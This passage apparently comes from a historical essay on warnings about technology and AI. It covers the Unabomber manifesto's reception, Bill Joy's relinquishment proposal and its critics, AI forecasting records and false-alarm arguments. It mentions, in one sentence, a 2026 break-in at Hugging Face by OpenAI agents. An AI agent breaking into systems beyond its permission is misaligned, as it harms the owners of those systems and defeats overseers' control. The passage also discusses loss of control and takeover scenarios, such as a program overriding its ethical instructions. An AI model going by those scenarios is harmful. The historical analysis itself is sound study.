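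In *Unabomber*, a column for the Los Angeles Times, the journalist Virginia Postrel (1995) attacked the manifesto and Sale together. She quoted Sale's description of the text as "the statement of a rational and serious man" and called it the statement of a monster. She thought the manifesto opposed the pursuit of knowledge itself, because it dismissed scientific curiosity as absurd and looked forward to a time when few technical books survived. This is a fair reading of Kaczynski, but she was less fair to Sale, whom she presented as belonging to the non-violent form of the same movement. She also advised the FBI to pay close attention to the passage on scientists' motives because it was so much more specific than the rest. This was shrewd, since the author turned out to be a former mathematician.

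Other commentators used the manifesto against their political opponents. After an anti-government extremist bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995, many on the American left had blamed the Republican Party and the gun lobby. According to Fleming, conservatives retaliated in September by blaming environmentalists for the Unabomber. The broadcaster Tony Snow said the manifesto sounded like a book by Vice President Al Gore. Fleming thinks the "ecoterrorist" label largely comes from this quarrel.

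Technology enthusiasts were unimpressed. Cromwell (1995) told the Cypherpunks mailing list that modern cryptography disproved the claim that technology must keep taking away freedom. The list was for people who wanted to protect privacy with codes. Cryptography is a good counterexample, since a private citizen with a computer can now keep a secret from a government. Kaczynski could have answered that the citizen still depends on networks that large organisations run.

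Kaczynski identified as an anarchist, but anarchists disagreed about him. John Zerzan, an Oregon writer who rejected civilisation as well as industry, became one of his strongest defenders but objected that parcel bombs could easily kill children or postal workers. Fulano called Kaczynski's aim "scattershot" if he had meant to hit the people who make policy. According to Fulano, Kaczynski became a joke and a kind of folk hero, with bumper stickers reading "Don't Blame Me, I Voted for the Unabomber", but few people read more than excerpts of the manifesto.

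In his 1997 memoir, *Drawing Life*, Gelernter treated the attack as the act of an evil man and did not debate Kaczynski about technology. He had already published doubts of his own in *Mirror Worlds* (1991). That book predicted software models of whole cities and institutions, and it ends with a dialogue in which one speaker worries about what such software would do to people.

### The trial

The case came to court in Sacramento in late 1997. The government sought the death penalty, although David Kaczynski said he had come forward on the understanding that it would not. Ted Kaczynski's lawyers thought their best chance of saving his life was to argue that he was mentally ill, the description he most feared. He tried to replace them with a lawyer who would present the bombings as a political necessity, and then asked to represent himself. The judge refused both requests. In January 1998 Kaczynski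 pleaded guilty rather than hear his own lawyers call him insane, and on 4 May he received four life sentences.

Lawyers and commentators read the manifesto in different ways. *Unabomber Manifesto Revisited*, a Los Angeles Times column published soon after the arrest, predicted that prosecutors would care mostly about the manifesto's typing, which they might match to a typewriter in the cabin. The defence treated its beliefs about technology as symptoms of paranoia, and a psychiatrist gave Kaczynski a provisional diagnosis of schizophrenia. The prosecution said that he was sane and that the ideas were a cover for hatred. The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the text alone was compelling evidence of sanity. He found the language clear and the argument careful, and said that if its author was mad, Rousseau, Paine and Marx were "scarcely more sane". Michael Mello, a legal scholar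 who corresponded with Kaczynski at length, called the evidence of schizophrenia "surprisingly flimsy".

People with serious delusions can write clear prose, which weakens Wilson's argument. Fleming makes the more careful claim that Kaczynski was depressed and anxious, but that there is little evidence he was psychotic. Kaczynski had already written in the manifesto that society mostly defines mental health as behaving in the way the system needs. On that view, any diagnosis of him would confirm his theory rather than discredit it. The Los Angeles Times columnist applied the theory to Kaczynski himself, and suggested that bomb-making was a surrogate activity that gave some purpose to an empty life.

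A reporter who covered the case for The New Yorker and later wrote about it in Smithsonian Magazine concluded that Kaczynski had been denied his day in court because nobody in power wanted to hear his message. His defense lawyers simply wanted to keep him alive, but as a result, no court ever examined the manifesto as an argument.

### Silence about intelligent machines

The press and officials of 1995 to 1998 paid very little attention to what the manifesto says about artificial intelligence. Reno, Freeh and the FBI agents quoted in the newspapers talked about public safety and clues to the author. Hernandez's list of the subjects in the August excerpts did not include intelligent machines, and Postrel, Cromwell and the Los Angeles Times columnist did not mention them either. McFadden's only reference to them was the phrase "nightmarish vision of humanity enslaved by machines", which is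 misleading because Kaczynski expected people to drift into dependence on machines.

Kaczynski did not press the subject of machine intelligence himself. In his 1995 letter to Gelernter, he mocked "techno-nerds" and complained about *Mirror Worlds*. The harms he blamed on computers were invasion of privacy, genetic engineering and damage to the environment. If machine intelligence had been his main objection to computing, a computer scientist would have been the natural person to tell.

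Michael Weinstein, a political theorist at Purdue University, was one of at least two exceptions. He ignored the manifesto until a student and a colleague urged him to read it, and then called it the most profound social theory he had read in years. In a newspaper article written after Kaczynski became the suspect, he said the wilderness theme had distracted most readers. He thought the important part was the forecast that genetic engineering, behaviour modification and artificial intelligence would replace human beings with manufactured ones. He imagined people living in a "hospice society" while they waited for androids to take over. Weinstein praised the forecast for its realism but did not ask how likely it was or how soon it might come true.

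Fulano did raise a strong objection to the passage, which warned that turning the machines off would one day be suicide. Fulano answered that people already depended on machines that much, and that Kaczynski was recommending exactly this suicide.

The neglect is not very surprising, because the passage is a small part of a long text, AI had produced few impressive results by 1995, and for the first six months people read the text mainly to work out who had written it. The passage reached a wide audience only in 2000, when Bill Joy quoted it at length in *Wired*.

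## Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research

Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company he co-founded. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), his cover story for the April issue of *Wired*, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms and molecules) might make people extinct. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research in these fields. He took Kaczynski's warning about intelligent machines seriously, but he condemned the bombings and did not want to bring down industry.

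### An unsigned quotation

In the autumn of 1998, Joy met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a technology conference. Kurzweil was telling a philosopher that people would turn into robots or merge with them, and he gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy was most troubled by a long quotation about people drifting into dependence on machines, or living at the mercy of the few who controlled them. Kurzweil revealed only on the next page that Kaczynski had written it.

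Kaczynski had targeted Joy's friend David Gelernter, and Joy felt he could easily have been next. Joy called Kaczynski's actions "murderous and, in my view, criminally insane", but saw some merit in the passage and felt he had to confront it. He began handing the book to friends and watching their reactions as they learned who had written the passage. In *Wired*, he likewise printed the quotation before naming Kaczynski.

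Naming an author only after quoting him makes readers judge the argument first, but it can backfire. In the *Wired* interview *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), Joy said he wished people reading his essay online could tell more easily when he was speaking and when he was quoting the Unabomber.

Joy could have found the same worry in more respectable writers than Kaczynski. The futurist Max More complained in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that Joy was ignorant of earlier thinking about future technologies. More had a point, since Joy's essay never mentions Turing, Wiener, Good, Vinge or Weizenbaum.

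Joy also slightly misread the passage as being about unintended consequences, such as the resistant bacteria produced by the overuse of antibiotics. The drift Kaczynski described could happen without any unforeseen consequences. Joy came closer to the point when he asked his friend Danny Hillis, who had helped found a supercomputer company, about merging with robots. Hillis, who was at peace with the prospect, said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, which is just what Kaczynski had warned about.

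### Why Joy thought the new technologies were worse than the bomb

To build a nuclear weapon, a country needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to get, and it used to need secret information too. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge. As computers improved, a small group or even one person might be able to design a new disease on a PC and make it.

Joy also worried that the products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a molecule-sized machine might multiply. To use invented figures, if one doubled in number every hour, there would be about a million after 20 hours. If defenders then destroyed 99% of them, the remaining 10,000 or so would grow back to a million in less than seven hours. Joy made a similar point when he told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that a defence against engineered viruses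 would have to stop every one.

Joy's argument fits germs much better than it fits intelligent machines. Wiener's war game could destroy a country without copying itself, and people could come to depend on machines that never reproduce. Joy mostly imagined robots with bodies, and thought that copying inside a computer network was at worst a nuisance. But today's AI systems are programs, and anyone who has the files can copy them. Kaczynski's passage first made Joy worry about intelligent machines, but the remedy Joy proposed was mainly for the danger of things that copy themselves.

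### Relinquishment

Joy considered other ways to avoid the danger. He thought that people who fled into space would probably face the same problems there. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, had suggested protecting all life on Earth with a kind of artificial immune system. Joy objected that it might attack the life it was supposed to protect, as immune systems sometimes do.

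Joy concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This was far narrower than what Kaczynski wanted. Joy thought the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably, and he approved of rice engineered to contain vitamin A, if scientists developed it carefully.

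Joy modeled his proposal on the American decision to give up biological weapons. These weapons take great effort to invent but are easy to copy, so the United States was safer if it never developed them. Treaties against biological weapons followed in 1972 and against chemical weapons in 1993. Joy wanted similar agreements for the new technologies, with inspections of companies as well as government laboratories. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if they suffered for it. He admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy and trade secrets.

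The model is less encouraging than Joy made it sound. The 1972 treaty provides for no regular inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Biological weapons were also fairly easy for the United States to give up, because it had nuclear weapons and no industry was making large profits from biological ones, whereas Joy himself expected the new technologies to be very profitable.

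### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers and said he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible, but he objected to giving up the research. He asked whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that their treatments are cancelled because somebody might misuse the same techniques. He also thought a broad ban would fail. Many industries were making things smaller for different reasons, so nanotechnology was not a single project that someone could stop. If responsible laboratories gave it up, development would continue underground, and terrorists would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise".

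Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski in this reply too, at first calling him only "one observer". This time he used part of the manifesto's argument against reform. He agreed that the good and bad parts of technology were deeply entangled, but thought the benefits outweighed the harm.

His own proposals suggest that people can sometimes separate the two. He favoured what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, proposed that researchers should not build machines able to replicate in a natural environment. Another proposal was that machines should not carry the instructions for copying themselves, but should have to get them from a secure central computer, which could withhold them.

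Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can work. He put the damage they did at much less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit people got from computers and networks. People were fairly relaxed about viruses because they rarely kill anyone, and he expected a far more intense response to anything deadly.

Joy could have answered most of this. He had asked people to give up only research that was too dangerous, which need not include most cancer research. A ban might also slow underground work, since terrorists depend on methods and equipment that open laboratories develop. And people who die, unlike computers, can't be restored from a backup. When Covid-19 spread in 2020, the response was as intense as Kurzweil had predicted, and several vaccines were ready within a year, but well over a million people had already died. Kurzweil's warning about underground research is strongest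 when a government is secretly breaking the ban, as the Soviet case shows.

But Joy never specified which research was too dangerous, so his critics had to guess. Kurzweil thought he and Joy disagreed only about how narrowly to define the research that should be given up.

### Brown and Duguid's reply

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, accused Joy of "tunnel vision" in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) and a longer essay, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001). They argued that he saw how fast the technology was advancing but overlooked the courts, regulators, protesters and customers who might slow it down.

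Their main example was nuclear power. In 1940 a physicist predicted that uranium would soon heat homes and run cars. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were only about 100. Technical problems, protest and regulation had slowed the industry. Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers, farmers and governments turned against them.

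Brown and Duguid also argued that nothing replicates on its own. An invasive seaweed spread off the coast of France because the conditions there suited it and it had no predators. Early artificial replicators would be feeble and would depend on carefully controlled surroundings, which people could use to contain them. This is a good objection to the simple doubling in the example above, which would stop once the replicators ran out of what they needed. It is less reassuring about engineered germs, because they replicate inside people.

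The nuclear example is also less reassuring than it looks. Public opposition could slow nuclear power partly because power stations are large and expensive, and the people who live near them can vote. Protests and treaties did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Resistance to nuclear power also grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, whereas Joy feared an accident so bad that nobody would be able to learn from it. Brown and Duguid thought such a disaster was much harder to cause than to contain, and so far they have been right. But they were wrong to take comfort from the limits of computers, which they thought were almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language.

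They gave Joy credit for raising the alarm, because a warning can prompt people to prevent what it predicts. In 2000 they cited the economist Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply, as an example of this. A year later they said he was wrong because farming improved and people moved to cities, and they blamed his exaggeration for harsh laws against the poor. The second account is more convincing, and it makes Malthus a poor example of a useful warning.

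Brown and Duguid's best criticism was that Joy's remedy was too weak for the danger he described. If one person could destroy the world, principled scientists' refusal to work on certain projects would not help much. They wanted "radically new institutions", like those Americans had created in the early 1900s to cope with industrial cities. Their criticism was a little unfair, because Joy had also proposed treaties and inspections, but he had not worked out who would run them.

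### What Joy did next

The essay made Joy famous well beyond the computer industry. By October 2000, he was giving at least one talk or writing one article a week on the subject, according to Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*. In an April interview with Salon, *Killjoy* (2000), he said he had sent the essay to a few hundred senior colleagues at Sun and that about 25 had replied, all supportively. About 1,000 people came to hear him and others debate at Stanford, but he thought everyone was "a very long way from any prospect of any action". When the essay came out, he had told Markoff (2000), who reported on it, that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development.

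Joy tried to turn the essay into a book, and he told Schlender (2003), in *Joy After Sun*, that this had taken up a lot of the past couple of years. He told Reiss that he had written two manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought nobody needed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the second, he proposed what to do, but he held it back because he was not satisfied with his answers. By then he had left Sun and no longer wanted governments to control the research. He wanted scientists to police themselves, and he told Reiss that it would take a "catastrophe" to get them to accept this.

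In 2004, Joy suggested that companies doing risky research should have to buy insurance against catastrophes (New York Times, *Proceed With Caution*, 2004). This would give insurers a reason to study the risks and charge for them. It would not work for the worst disasters, because no insurer could pay for the destruction of life on Earth. Joy had made much the same point about holding developers liable in a footnote to his essay.

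The next year Joy and Kurzweil wrote a newspaper article together about the genome of the 1918 flu virus, which scientists had published. Boing Boing (2005) quotes them as calling the publication "extremely foolish". According to the Foresight Institute, they asked for international agreements to limit such publications and a huge programme to develop defences against new viruses. Joy had dismissed the idea of shields in 2000 but now supported building one. Kurzweil was applying his fine-grained relinquishment to a particular piece of knowledge, though the genome stayed public.

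In October 1999, Joy gave an early version of the essay as a talk at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He hoped the Academy would take up the subject in a lasting way, alongside the Pugwash conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957. But he did not build an organisation to pursue relinquishment, and the American nanotechnology law of 2003 mainly funded more research.

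### What relinquishment would have required

Joy's proposal required someone to decide which research to give up. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought this was impossible. In extracts from his reply, published by the Foresight Institute as *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he says people cannot tell even in hindsight whether cars were a good thing, so they can hardly judge new technologies in advance. He overstates the problem, since governments banned leaded petrol without deciding whether cars were good. But the research that led to modern AI would have been hard to identify. In 2000 few researchers expected much from neural networks, and the one that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 ran on graphics chips made for video games. A list of forbidden research aimed at self-copying robots would probably not have included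 neural networks or graphics chips.

Governments would then have had to agree on the list and check that everyone kept to it. In 1999 the US Senate had rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, although instruments can detect a large nuclear explosion from the other side of the world. Joy's inspectors would have needed to search private companies' files and tell a forbidden project from a permitted one that used the same equipment.

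Nobody had the power to arrange this. Joy could not slow the development of computer chips, and told Salon that he had sent his essay to Andy Grove and Gordon Moore, who had built the chip maker Intel, "but that's all I can do". A company that stopped alone would have lost business to its rivals, and a government that stopped alone would have faced the problem Vinge had described. Scientific societies could have written an oath but had no power to search laboratories.

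In the 1970s, the National Institutes of Health set safety rules for experiments that combine DNA from different species. It paid for much of the research, so it could withdraw money from laboratories that broke the rules. Joy thought companies were paying for almost all the work he feared, so no single funder could enforce rules in this way. He told Walker that society lacked the institutions to make such decisions and would have to develop them. Brown and Duguid had reached the same conclusion, but none of the three said who should start developing them.

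## The case that the warnings were false alarms

Joy and his critics disagreed about the remedy, but they all thought the dangers deserved some response. Others have thought the danger from thinking machines is imaginary, or too remote to be worth anyone's time. In their view the warnings were false alarms, meaning the harm would not have happened even if nobody had acted on them.

### A fear that keeps coming back

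The sceptics' best evidence is the history of the warnings. In his 1959 lecture Wiener admitted that Butler's prediction had not come true, but he thought things had changed because machines had advanced so far and so fast. Pessimists Archive finds the same claim today in the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, who helped build the neural network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for some twenty years. It concludes that "this time - like last time - it is different". It adds that newspapers presented Wiener as a better-educated Butler, an expert whom ordinary readers could hardly question. The mass unemployment Wiener feared did not arrive, so Hinton's standing as an expert does not guarantee that he is right either.

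Sceptics also think false alarms do harm. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse. Its president, Robert Atkinson, argued that such talk would frighten the public and politicians and erode support for useful research. The alarmists he had in mind included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk. Musk was himself funding the development of AI through OpenAI, which he had helped found the month before.

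Atkinson's worry is reasonable in principle, since people can die when an alarm delays a good medicine. But it is hard to find similar harm from warnings in the earlier history of AI. The AI winters followed broken promises, which damaged the field much more than warnings did.

### The arguments for not worrying

The fullest collections of sceptical arguments come from an opponent of scepticism, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts about 35 objections into six groups and lists insults that sceptics use, such as "fearmongers" and "AI weenies". He calls the most extreme sceptics "deniers", comparing them to people who deny climate change. A longer survey with the same main title (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) sorts the objections by the kind of mistake each involves, which seems to assume that they are all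 mistaken.

Yampolskiy also doubts that most AI researchers are the right people to ask. He says an expert on cement need not know where to put a building's emergency exits. That is true, but people usually take up AI safety because they are already worried, so asking only them favours worried answers. In 2009 a panel of AI researchers, convened by their American professional society, was sceptical about both an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Its members knew the field, though they might have been wrong.

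Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, objected that every doomsday story depends on a long chain of "if-then contingencies" and fails if any link fails. This is a good reason to distrust detailed stories. If a story has five steps, and each is 60% likely once the previous ones have happened, the whole story is only about 8% likely. But there may be more than one route to disaster. With three independent stories like this, the chance that at least one comes true is about 22%. Yampolskiy thinks the hardest route to rule out is someone building a dangerous machine on purpose.

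Andrew Ng, a leading researcher in deep learning, compared worrying about dangerous superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the reply that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. According to the reply, a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

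Michael Littman, another computer scientist, said that designing safety mechanisms so early was like engineering airbags "before we've thought of the idea of cars". For most of the period since Butler he was probably right. It is hard to think of any technical work in 1965 that would have made the AI systems of 2026 safer. But this is an argument for waiting, like McCarthy's in the 1970s, and someone could accept it and still think the danger was real. It also stops applying once the technology exists.

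Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety himself, gave a more hopeful argument. He expected AI systems to fail in small ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and people to learn from the small failures. As an example, he cited the fairness research that followed the discovery that some AI systems treated people unfairly. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in 2026 was another such small failure. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that nobody knows how a future system will fail, so the small failures may not resemble the large one.

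### Distant machines and present harms

A separate criticism is that talk about machines of the distant future draws attention away from the harm computers already do, such as invasions of privacy and discrimination. A politician who has given a speech about superintelligence may feel he has dealt with AI, and never ask why a program refused a constituent a loan.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that there is only a "false appearance of scarcity", because work on safe machines helps with both kinds of problem. But a parliamentary committee has limited time, and some research on superintelligent machines would not help the person who wanted the loan.

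Still, this criticism fits the early warners poorly. Wiener wrote to the car workers' union about jobs years before he lectured about war games. Weizenbaum complained about government surveillance, and the group that met at Villa Serbelloni in 1972 discussed who should be allowed to search large databases. The criticism fits Joy better, since he wrote mainly about machines and germs that did not exist yet.

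### The forecasts and their dates

The most embarrassing forecast appeared in November 1970 in Darrach's *Life* magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*. The article described a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a ramp, push it against a platform, roll up it and push a block off the top. It also quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. That machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius.

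Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. This is believable, because the article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". But Darrach checked the prediction with other researchers. Many thought it too hopeful, but a common reply was "give us 15 years", which was also wrong.

Open Philanthropy (2016) suggests that the first AI researchers were optimistic because they believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could find these in chess as easily as anywhere else. In 1957 one of them, Herbert Simon, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

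According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the 67 computer scientists whom Donald Michie polled in 1972 disagreed about when machines would reach human-level intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a blog post written on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, reports that nobody chose 5 years, one person chose 10 years, 16 people chose 20 years, 20 people chose 50 years, and 26 people chose more than 50 years. These figures add up to 63 rather than 67.

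| Forecast | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | By 2000 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, as Darrach quoted him (1970): a machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Did not happen |
| Other researchers quoted by Darrach (1970): the same | 1985 | Did not happen |
| 17 of Michie's respondents (1972): a machine as intelligent as an adult | 1982 or 1992 | Did not happen |
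| 20 of Michie's respondents: the same | 2022 | Did not happen by then |
| 26 of Michie's respondents: the same | After 2022 | Not yet wrong |
| Vinge (1993): greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| Joy (2000): an intelligent robot becomes possible | 2030 | Still open |

The sceptics are right about the older forecasts, which missed by decades. Michie's respondents did better. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that they did not seem especially optimistic, and that almost three quarters of them had not yet been proved wrong. The middle answer was 50 years, or 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT was not as intelligent as an adult in most respects, but 2022 was not a bad guess at a time when a machine pushing a block off a platform was news.

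Michie also asked about the risk of a takeover. His respondents were split roughly between those who thought it negligible and those who thought it substantial, and far fewer called it overwhelming. Someone who expected no intelligent machine before 2022 could still think the risk substantial.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another considerably, and the most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. In 1970, Darrach's researchers had said 15 years. If people keep giving that answer decade after decade, they are probably guessing.

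Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, which would have supported the sceptics. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removes their evidence that experts know no more than other people, but it does not show that experts predict well.

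Sotala's later post raises another problem with lists of failed predictions. People who volunteer a forecast may differ from people who are asked for one. A researcher who thinks AI is ten years away has an exciting article to write, while one who thinks it is a century away probably writes about something else. Michie's survey is consistent with this, though Sotala admits it is only one example. The lists may therefore make the field look more gullible than it was.

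### Forecasters who were too slow

People who say that something will not happen soon are also making forecasts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI among its five cases. In the past two years, the forecasters who were wrong have mostly been the cautious ones.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. The general public and the "superforecasters", who have the best record at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

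He himself estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more hopeful than most forecasters, yet AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem on a par with the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

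Todd finds that not everything came earlier than forecast. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or national income by now, and they were right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts by August, and four had failed, including Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is a tiny sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions. Famous people may promise too much even when nearly everyone else underestimates progress.

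Sceptics can no longer say that AI forecasts always predict advances too early. But the recent surprises do not prove the warnings right, because a machine that solves a famous mathematical problem may still be easy to switch off.

### What a missed date refutes

A warning like Good's contains at least two claims: that people will build a certain kind of machine by a certain time, and that they may be unable to control it. If that time passes without the machine, only the claim about timing has failed.

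Minsky's remarks in *Life* are a good example because the dates were so wrong. Asked why people could not simply unplug a dangerous computer, he said that switching off a system that ran a country's economy would be "like cutting off its food supply". He added that the Russians were only about three years behind, so the Americans would be at their mercy once their own system was off. Darrach adds that a computer able to write its own programs might, without any malice, write one that overrode its ethical instructions. Minsky said he had repeatedly told the Pentagon that this was "very dangerous country". Whether or not these were good reasons to worry, they were no weaker after 1978 had passed.

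The missed dates still give the sceptics some support. In Darrach's article, the machine was expected to go from average intelligence to genius in a few months. People who expected that probably thought intelligence was simple once someone had found the principle behind it, and the missed dates are evidence against that view. Darrach also reported that Mac Hack, a chess program that could beat some gifted amateurs, would probably beat the masters in four or five years. Deep Blue beat the world champion 27 years after the article. That doesn't refute Good's intelligence explosion, since people, not the programs themselves, were making the improvements, but it is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that the last steps will be quick.

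### How much past false alarms should count

Suppose someone thinks a danger is 10% likely to be real, and then hears a warning about it. How much the warning should raise that estimate depends on how much more often people warn about real dangers than about imaginary ones.

Imagine 1,000 possible dangers, of which 100 are real. If people warn about 60% of the real ones and 20% of the others, they give 60 true warnings and 180 false ones. A warning is then three times likelier if the danger is real, and the listener should raise his belief from 10% to 25%, because

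60 ÷ (60 + 180) = 25%.

Now suppose that a long history of false alarms convinces him that people warn about 40% of imaginary dangers. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. There are still 60 true warnings, but there are 360 false ones, and his belief should rise only to about 14%, because

60 ÷ (60 + 360) = 14.3%.

The sceptics are right that past false alarms make a new warning less convincing, but those alarms don't make the danger itself less likely. Even if people warned about real and imaginary dangers equally often, the listener would still put the chance of danger at 10%, as he did before the warning.

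Halving the ratio is probably too harsh here. Butler, Wiener and Good gave roughly the same warning, so it does not amount to three false alarms, and it has hardly had a chance to be proved wrong because it was about machines that nobody had built. (Three people who had all thought about *Erewhon* would not count as three independent witnesses in the warning's favour either.) The calculation also treats a warning as testimony, which is all it can be to someone who cannot check it. But anyone who can follow Wiener's argument about the war game can judge it without knowing how often he was right about other things.

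### Surviving so far

People have lived with computers for about 80 years, and computers have not taken over. How strongly this suggests that they won't depends on which danger is meant. If loss of control requires a machine much more capable than any yet built, people would have survived until now whether or not the danger was real, so their survival doesn't help settle the question.

The record of extinction predictions is also biased toward failures, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

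Survival does count against some of the other fears. Wiener warned about jobs being lost to machines that companies could soon buy, but companies bought them without causing mass unemployment. Darrach wrote in 1970 that dependence on computers was already irreversible, because the telephones, the power grid and the airlines would fail without them. He was right about the dependence, but people have kept replacing those computers whenever they wanted better ones. Fifty years of such replacements are modest evidence against Butler's and Kaczynski's idea that people who cannot do without machines have lost control of them.

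A sceptic can fairly object that a warning about machines nobody has built can never be proved wrong. This was a weakness in 1965, but it matters less as machines improve, because people can now test whether more capable systems are easier or harder to correct. One reader replied to the Pessimists Archive essay that "we are now" close to building such machines, though Wiener's generation never was.

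### False alarms about health and the environment

There have been too few warnings about AI to work out how often they are false, but there is a long record of warnings about health and the environment. For a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk had not existed.

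| What Hansen and Tickner found | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The science was unsettled | 32 | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| No government had acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power without its waste |
| Acting against one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which prevent botulism |
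| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

The other three false alarms were a maize disease that did much less damage in 1971 than American officials expected, the fear that irradiated food would harm consumers, and swine flu in 1976. Swine flu was the only one in which people died. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died, and the virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to "gamble on the side of caution" and vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and the programme was stopped after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because of reports of a rare nerve disease that was more common among them.

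Hansen and Tickner do not think Ford's decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew at the time. A person can be right to insure a house that never burns down. But one of the government's advisers had suggested a cheaper precaution, making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. His colleagues thought it would then take too long to distribute.

The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, attacked the review in an article published by Cambridge Network. It complained that an alarm could not count as false unless a government had acted on it. This is a serious objection. In 1998 a small study suggested that the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella, might cause autism. Large studies found no link, but many British parents had already refused the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner accept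 all this, yet they leave MMR out of the false alarms because health authorities never stopped recommending the vaccine. (The Alliance wrongly says that they treated the science as unsettled.)

The count depends heavily on the definition. If all 11 alarms on which no government acted were false, the total would rise from 4 to 15. If the 32 unsettled cases also turned out to be false, it would reach 47, or just over half. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

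Hansen and Tickner's review is good evidence that critics of regulation are too quick to call an alarm false, since at least 28 of the critics' own examples were real risks. It does not show how often warnings in general come true, because the critics chose the cases. It is even weaker evidence about AI, because scientists could test saccharin on rats, but nobody in 1965 had an ultraintelligent machine to test. Hansen and Tickner also define false alarms in a way that excludes any warning governments ignore, so the warnings from Butler, Wiener and Good would not count as false alarms even if they were wrong.

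## What governments and research bodies did about the warnings before 2023

People in power listened to some of the early warnings about machines, though retellings often say that nobody did. Some warnings got a hearing but no inquiry, and some inquiries produced no law, rule or money. In the United States, the fear about jobs had passed through all of these stages by 1966. The fear that people would lose control of machines cleverer than themselves seems not to have appeared in an American law until 2003, and then only in a clause about nanotechnology.

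### Wiener and the car workers

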